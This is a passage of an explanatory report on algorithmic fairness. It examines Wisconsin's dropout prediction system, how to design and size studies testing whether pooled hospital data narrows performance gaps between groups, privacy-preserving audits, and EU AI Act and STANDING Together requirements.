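The overall figure sounds worse than it is because a cut-off of 78.5% deliberately flags students who will probably graduate. Even a perfectly accurate model would flag students with a 70% chance of graduating, and would be "wrong" about 70% of them. Perdomo and colleagues found that just under 70% of high-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk and nearly 97% of low-risk students. Roughly half of the students who failed to graduate on time had been labeled high-risk.

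The racial difference is harder to interpret because a finding by Perdomo and colleagues seems to contradict it. The scores understated students' chances of graduating, and did so more for White students than for non-White students. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, White students had scores of about 0.35 and non-White students about 0.60. A White student was therefore more likely to graduate than a non-White student with the same score, so a high-risk label should have been a false alarm more often for White students.

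Both findings can be true if The Markup's rate is the share of *graduates* whom the system had flagged, rather than the share of flagged students who graduated. In 2022, 71% of Black students and 94% of White students in Wisconsin graduated on time. The table uses those graduation rates with invented numbers of flagged students.

| | Black students | White students |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
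| Graduate on time | 710 | 940 |
| Flagged | 400 | 60 |
| Flagged, but graduate on time | 240 | 42 |
| False alarms as a share of flagged students | 60% | 70% |
| False alarms as a share of graduates | 34% | 4% |

In this example, a flag is more reliable for Black students, but Black students who will graduate are about eight times as likely to be flagged.

The two kinds of error harm students differently. False alarms can stigmatise them, and students The Markup interviewed called the labels discouraging. Middle schools in Racine once used the predictions to choose students for a programme that included sending disruptive pupils to a separate classroom. The miscalibration that Perdomo and colleagues found could instead deprive students of help. If a school supported the students with the lowest scores, it would choose a White student ahead of a non-White student with the same real risk.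 The same problem affected disabled students and those from low-income families.

Training on statewide data did not prevent this gap, though there are no district models to show whether it narrowed the gap. The models learned from hundreds of thousands of students, so a shortage of records can't be the main cause. Perdomo and colleagues trained new models on the same state's data that were well calibrated for non-White, disabled and low-income students. However, they drew their training and test students at random from the same years, while the state had to apply its models to students who reached the same grade several years later than those in the training data. For example, its 2020–21 model for eighth grade learned from students who were in that grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. Part of the miscalibration may therefore come from changes over time, which adding more schools would not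 fix.

### Whether the warnings helped anyone graduate

Perdomo and colleagues used regression discontinuity to measure the effect of the high-risk label, comparing students just on either side of the cut-off. These students had nearly identical predicted risks, but only those on one side were labelled high risk, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off would probably come from the label.

The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. Five points would be a large effect, about the same as the difference in graduation rates between schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles in the state. But the estimate comes from 1,888 students and is compatible with no effect. The estimate fell to 2.4 points when the researchers included students further from the cut-off. For non-White students it was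 1.8 points, with an interval from −7 to nearly 11. The Markup, which saw the findings before publication, reported that the label had no effect, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

The study measures the effect of the label, not of any particular help, and schools used the label in very different ways. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores and did not systematically collect data on how schools used them. One superintendent told The Markup that the department "just handed us the data."

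### Choosing schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed predictions about individuals. They trained one model on everything known about each student and their surroundings, and another only on features of the school and district, such as average test scores, spending per pupil and local income. The second model therefore gave every student in the same environment the same score.

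Each model flagged the 11% of students with the highest predicted risk. On average, 61% of those flagged by the full model graduated on time, compared with 68% of those flagged by the school-and-district model. Perdomo and colleagues argue that this difference hardly matters. A programme that raised every participant's chance of graduating by five percentage points would help both groups equally. In a grade of 65,000 students, it would produce about 360 extra graduates with either model.

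That conclusion assumes that the programme works equally well for both sets of students. This assumption is plausible, and Perdomo and colleagues suggest that students on the school-based list may even respond better, because their attendance and test scores are higher. But if the aim is to reach students who would otherwise fail to graduate, the full model finds about a fifth more of them (39% of its list against 32%).

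The school-based list also misses struggling students in successful districts. It left out about 10% of the students in the test data even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues reply that these students attend better-resourced schools, where staff have more time for them.

The school-based model works so well because Wisconsin's districts are sharply divided by race and income. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. At those five schools, more than two thirds of students are Black or Hispanic, and over 90% qualify for free or reduced-price lunches. School features also help predict an individual student's race. A model that used only those features was wrong about whether a student was White 17% of the time, compared with 25% for always guessing the more common answer. Perdomo and colleagues warn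 against applying their findings to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

Massachusetts made a student lender stop using a measure of the applicant's college, whereas Perdomo and colleagues recommend that Wisconsin base its dropout predictions on the student's school and drop race and other individual features. The cases differ because a high predicted risk can raise the price of a loan, which harms the borrower, while in Wisconsin it would bring extra money or smaller classes, which would help everybody at the school. Venzke also recommends using aggregate data where it is good enough, because it protects privacy and avoids treating individuals differently by race.

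In 2011, before it built the system, Wisconsin's education department proposed something similar, asking for $20 million to send directly to struggling districts, according to The Markup. The governor cut that money along with nearly $800 million in other school funding, and the department turned to predictions instead.

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023, telling districts that it wanted to explore tools that better met the needs of schools and students. It advised them to rely on their local data in the meantime.

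## What a study would have to show

The intensive-care experiment by Tan and colleagues comes closest of the pooling studies to directly testing whether diverse data makes models fairer, because it compared adding another hospital's records with adding more records from the same hospital. But settling the question would require a few more ways of training the model and a far larger test.

### Six versions of the model

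Suppose a large hospital has 10,000 training records and four partners have at least 2,000 each. The researchers pretend that the large hospital starts with only 2,000 and train six versions of the same model.

| Version | Training records | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 2,000 from the hospital itself | The starting point |
| Pooled | 2,000 from each of the five hospitals | The joint effect of more records and more varied ones |
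| Pooled, cut to local size | 400 from each of the five hospitals | Diversity without volume |
| Local, enlarged | 10,000 from the hospital itself | Volume without diversity |
| Federated | The same 10,000 as the pooled version, left where they are | The effect of the training method |
| Pooled, with a fairness method | The same 10,000, with extra weight on some groups | What a correction adds to wider data |

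Suppose the gap in sensitivity between two groups is 12 points with the local model and 6 with the pooled one. The drop could come from the pool's greater volume, its diversity, or both. If the gap is 11 points with the cut-down pool and 7 with the enlarged local data, volume accounts for about five of the six points and diversity for one, so the hospital could wait and collect more of its own records. If those two figures are reversed, diversity accounts for about five points, and the hospital needs data from other institutions.

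Only a large hospital can supply the enlarged local dataset, but small hospitals have gained most from joint training. A study can get around this by starting with only 2,000 or 500 of a large hospital's records, though its patients may still differ from those of a small rural hospital.

The cut-down pool also complicates the comparison, because it replaces most of the hospital's own records. If the model trained on it does worse at that hospital, the loss of local records could be the reason. The comparison is cleaner at a hospital outside the network, where neither model has any local records. The best evidence that diversity helps would be a smaller gap between groups at outside hospitals with the mixed 2,000 records than with the local 2,000. The gap would have to be smaller because the worse-served group's results improved, not because the other group's got worse.

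"Diversity" could mean either more institutions or a more even mix of groups. Researchers can separate these by drawing the reduced pooled sample twice, once with the original hospital's racial mix and once with a larger share of the under-represented group. They should also apply the fairness method to the local model to test whether the method needs the wider data.

All versions of the model should use the same features and be tested on the same patients. Each should also flag the same share of patients, since a model can raise its sensitivity just by flagging more people.

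Tan and colleagues found that adding a hospital's own records generally improved accuracy, both overall and for the racial groups, but that adding outside records was usually better. This is weak evidence that diversity helps, because each hospital had one way to add its own records and 11 ways to add someone else's. Even if all 12 were equally good, an outside source would usually come out best by chance.

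### Results for each group at each hospital

The study should report sensitivity, false alarms and calibration for each group at each hospital, because sensitivity alone can mislead. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model generally performs differently for groups whose health differs.

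For example, suppose that in both group X and group Y, 40% of people with high blood pressure have an illness and 5% of everyone else does. A model predicts these risks exactly and flags everyone with high blood pressure, who make up half of X and a fifth of Y. Although its predicted risks are right for both groups, it detects 89% of the ill people in X and 67% of those in Y, and it wrongly flags 39% of the healthy people in X and 14% of those in Y.

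Pfohl and colleagues recommend a weighted comparison as one remedy. If researchers weight the people in group Y so that half of them have high blood pressure, the model's sensitivity is 89% for both groups. But suppose instead that the illness produces the same signs in everybody and differs only in being more common in X. A model that ignores group membership then has the same sensitivity and false alarm rate in both groups, but its predicted risks can't be right for both. So researchers need to say why they think the groups differ before deciding which gaps count as unfair.

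Comparing the six versions avoids part of this problem because they are all tested on the same patients. If a gap narrows from one version to another, the change comes from the model rather than the patients.

The researchers should then split the overall gap into a part that arises inside hospitals and a part that arises because the groups attend different ones:

$$\text{gap} = \sum_k \bar{w}_k\,(s_{X,k} - s_{Y,k}) \;+\; \sum_k (w_{X,k} - w_{Y,k})\,\bar{s}_k$$

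Here $s_{X,k}$ is the sensitivity for group X at hospital $k$, $w_{X,k}$ is the share of X's ill patients treated there, and bars denote the average of the two groups. The first sum is the within-hospital part of the gap, and the second is the between-hospital part. In the earlier two-hospital example with a five-point difference inside each hospital, the eight-point gap splits into five points within hospitals and three between them. Gaps that run in opposite directions at different hospitals cancel in the first sum, so the study should also list each hospital's gap.

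A study should also keep some hospitals out of training entirely, as site-preserved validation does for cancer slides, and it should hold out more than a few. If the true gap varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 6 points, the average over five outside hospitals has a standard error of 2.7 points, however many patients each one has. With 20 hospitals, the standard error falls to 1.3 points. Rotating which hospitals are left out lets every hospital serve as a test.

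None of this helps if the recorded diagnoses are wrong. Suppose doctors overlook 10% of the ill people in group X and 30% in group Y, and the model finds 80% of the recorded cases in each group and none of the overlooked ones. Its real sensitivity is 72% for X and 56% for Y, but measured against the records it is 80% for both. The researchers therefore need a better measure of illness for a random sample of patients, such as a laboratory test or a second reading by specialists. The sample has to include people with no recorded diagnosis, because the overlooked cases are among them.

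Even with perfect labels, hospital records would leave out people who never reached a hospital. Pfohl and colleagues show that if both illness and group membership affect who gets into the data, a model can be wrong about the population even when it is right about every group in the records. Testing on the same records would not reveal this error. They also point out that fairness depends on what people do with the predictions, so a full study would measure patients' outcomes, just as the evaluation of Wisconsin's dropout warnings measured graduation.

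### How many patients the study needs

Only ill people count towards sensitivity, so the size of the test depends on how many ill people it includes from each group. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a general formula. When both groups have the same number of ill people, it reduces to

$$m = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[s_X(1-s_X) + s_Y(1-s_Y)\right]}{d^2}$$

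where $m$ is the number of ill people needed from each group, $s_X$ and $s_Y$ are the sensitivities, and $d$ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a gap that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance, called the power, of finding one that is. With sensitivities near 0.8 and a difference of 5 points, $m$ is 7.84 × 0.32 / 0.0025, or about 1,000. At the 5.5% death rate in the eICU records, that means about 18,000 patients from each group.

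*KAISEN* (2026), a system for auditing clinical risk models by group, gives a similar requirement of roughly 8,000 patients per group. But its simulations show 73% power at 8,000 and 88% at 12,000, so the true number is probably nearer 10,000. None of the 78 groups in its benchmark had 8,000 patients. The median group had 308 test patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

If sensitivity is again near 0.8, the same formula implies that even the large eICU simulation by Tertulino and colleagues could reliably detect only gaps of at least about 8 points between White and Black patients, 13 between White and Hispanic patients, and 19 between White and Asian patients.

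A single hospital is much worse off. If 25 people from a group die in its test set, the standard error of the sensitivity is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{25}} = 0.08$$

so a measured sensitivity of 80% is compatible with anything from about 64% to 96%. Two groups of that size would have to differ by more than 30 points for the hospital to detect it reliably. No way of training the model changes this, because the limit comes from the test set.

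This is why pooled evaluation data may matter more than pooled training data. Forty hospitals with 25 deaths each have 1,000 in total, and pooling them cuts the standard error from 8 points to 1.3. Hospitals can also use pooled test data to evaluate any model, including one they built alone or bought. By comparison, pooling the training records of the large hospitals in Chicago and Boston raised the AUC by less than 0.01.

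However, the pooled figure is the network's average, and one hospital could have an unusually large gap. A reasonable compromise is to combine the hospital's own measured gap with the network's average, much as a lender combines a college's own default rate with the average for all colleges. If true gaps vary between hospitals by 6 points, a hospital with 25 deaths in each group should give its own gap a weight of about 22% and the network's average 78%.

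The test set should also be split between groups according to how variable the measure is in each group, which Singh, Xia and colleagues show is the best split, rather than mirror the population. Suppose group Y makes up 10% of patients, and the condition affects 5% of Y and 10% of everyone else. A test set that mirrors the population would need about 106,000 people to detect a five-point difference in sensitivity. With the best split, in which Y makes up 59% of the test set, about 29,000 would be enough.

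To link diversity to fairness, a study has to detect a *change* in the gap, which can be even harder than detecting the gap itself. If two versions of the model are tested on different patients, detecting a five-point narrowing takes about 2,000 ill people per group. If they are tested on the same patients and disagree about one ill person in ten, about 630 per group are enough. *CheXclusion* tested each chest X-ray model on different patients, so it lacked this advantage.

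A small study can easily miss a real gap between groups. Singh, Xia and colleagues therefore suggest that a developer auditing its own model might reverse the test and presume the model unfair until the data show that the gap is below a stated tolerance.

### Auditing without collecting everyone's race

A hospital can contribute to a pooled test without sharing any patient records. Calculating a model's sensitivity and false-alarm rate requires only four counts for each group: ill people it flagged, ill people it missed, healthy people it flagged, and healthy people it did not flag. Secure aggregation hides even these counts by masking what each site sends, so that the server learns only the sum (*Fairis*, 2026).

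Suppose three hospitals' models correctly flagged 18, 7 and 30 ill Black patients. Each pair of hospitals privately agrees on a random number: 412 for the first and second, 95 for the first and third, and 260 for the second and third. In each pair, one hospital adds the number to its count and the other subtracts it.

| Hospital | True count | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| One | 18 | 18 + 412 + 95 = 525 |
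| Two | 7 | 7 − 412 + 260 = −145 |
| Three | 30 | 30 − 95 − 260 = −325 |
| Total | 55 | 55 |

The random numbers cancel, so the server gets the right total but can't work out any hospital's count. If the same method gives a total of 75 ill Black patients, the network's sensitivity for Black patients is 73%.

The hospitals can also use secure sums to split the gap into its two parts. They first find the overall gap and the number of ill patients in each group. Each hospital then calculates its weight, $\bar{w}_k$, multiplies it by its gap and submits the product to another secure sum. The total is the within-hospital part, and subtracting it from the overall gap leaves the between-hospital part. A hospital with no ill patients from one of the groups has no gap to submit, so the researchers would have to leave it out or combine it with another.

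Ali, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees*, use encryption for a similar purpose. Each site encrypts its counts, the server adds them up without decrypting them, and several participants must cooperate to decrypt the totals. The system also rejects impossible counts, such as more flagged patients than total patients, but it can't catch a false count that is plausible.

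Exact totals can still reveal something about individuals when a group is small, so each site also adds random noise to its counts. A number called $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values giving more privacy. At the paper's setting of 0.5, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 3 people, and it accumulates across sites. With 40 hospitals and 25 deaths at each, it would add an error of about 1.5 points to the 1.3 points from sampling, leaving the test about as precise as a noise-free one with 420 deaths instead of 1,000.

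Ali and colleagues also derive a limit on how much privacy is possible:

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{2}{\tau \times n_{\min}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the precision wanted and $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group. To check a gap to within 5 points at their setting of $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the smaller group must have at least 80 people. With 30 people, $\varepsilon$ must be at least 1.3. The smallest groups therefore get either weaker privacy or a less precise audit.

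These methods don't help when institutions never recorded the attribute. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, describe how LinkedIn deals with this. Only about 6% of its US members have reported their race, so its system also uses surnames, locations and census tables to estimate the probability that a member belongs to each racial group. One team holds these estimates and another holds the model's scores. The teams combine the two under encryption and decrypt only the totals, and LinkedIn's rules set a minimum size for the populations measured.

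This shows that such an audit can run at scale, but the estimates are poorly suited to hospital networks. Because location is an input, the method will tend to count a Black patient in a mostly White area as partly White. Location also influences which hospital people attend, so errors in estimated race would differ between hospitals and could distort the split between the two parts of the gap.

People who volunteer their details when asked directly may not represent everyone. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), on monitoring hiring algorithms, warns of this problem, although it finds that group measures need only standard secure operations. LinkedIn's researchers had the same difficulty with a survey. When they tried to correct for who had answered, they got the direction of the bias right but struggled to estimate its size.

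### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act is more specific about representative data than about measured results. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the data for training, validating and testing high-risk AI systems must be "sufficiently representative" and have suitable statistical properties for the groups the system will be used on. Pooling datasets is an accepted way to meet this standard. But the data must also reflect the particular geographical and practical setting, so records from five city hospitals would not automatically be enough for a rural one.

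Article 10 also requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to examine their data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. Providers must also state their assumptions about what the data measure, which seems to cover using cost as a label for need. But the article doesn't specify a measure of performance, an acceptable gap between groups or how many people from each group a test needs. The Act covers accuracy in a separate article.

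Checking for bias usually requires data on race or health, which EU law protects as special categories of personal data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the permission to use such data from Article 10 to a new Article 4a and extended it to providers of other AI systems and to organisations that use AI systems. They can use the data only where it is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias.

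One condition is that the data is "not transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties". This appears to rule out using this permission to gather patients' race records from many hospitals in one place. Secure aggregation fits the condition much better, since each hospital uses its own records and only totals are revealed, though a total for a handful of people might still count as personal data.

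The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. They also delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and by 12 months for AI in regulated products, according to the information page *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Annex III includes education and credit decisions, and its rules now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Humans in the Loop's *EU AI Act Training Data*.

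The STANDING Together recommendations put more emphasis on results. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out 29 recommendations, 18 for people who create health datasets and 11 for people who use them. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. The recommendations are voluntary, though regulators and funders can make them compulsory.

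Developers should identify in advance the groups at risk of worse results, include them in the data where possible and say where they are under-represented. They should then report the model's performance for each group, with its uncertainty, and compare the groups. If they changed the model to alter how results differ between groups, for example by using a separate cut-off for each group, they should explain how. Alderman and colleagues do not endorse such methods, because researchers are still debating whether the methods are valid.

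Under the recommendations, people who combine sources should explain how they chose them and how they merged categories such as race. This also matters for secure totals, because if one hospital counts Hispanic patients as a racial group and another records ethnicity separately, the sum means little. Dataset creators should also flag labels that are likely to be biased, including proxies such as cost.

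| Part of the study | Article 10 | STANDING Together |
|---|---|---|
| Representative data | Required | Recommended, with gaps reported |
| Results for each group | Examination for bias required, no measure named | Recommended, with uncertainty |
| Results for each hospital | Not required, but the data must suit the setting | No specific recommendation |
| Check on the label | Assumptions about what the data measure | Description of labels at high risk of bias |
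| Comparison with a less diverse model | Not required | No specific recommendation |

A developer could therefore pool ten hospitals' records and meet the requirement for representative data without finding out whether pooling narrowed any gap. The requirement could even make gaps harder to measure if developers take it to mean that a test set must mirror the population, because in the example above they would then need to test 106,000 people instead of 29,000. The phrase "appropriate statistical properties" in Article 10 seems to allow including more people from small groups, but the article doesn't say so.
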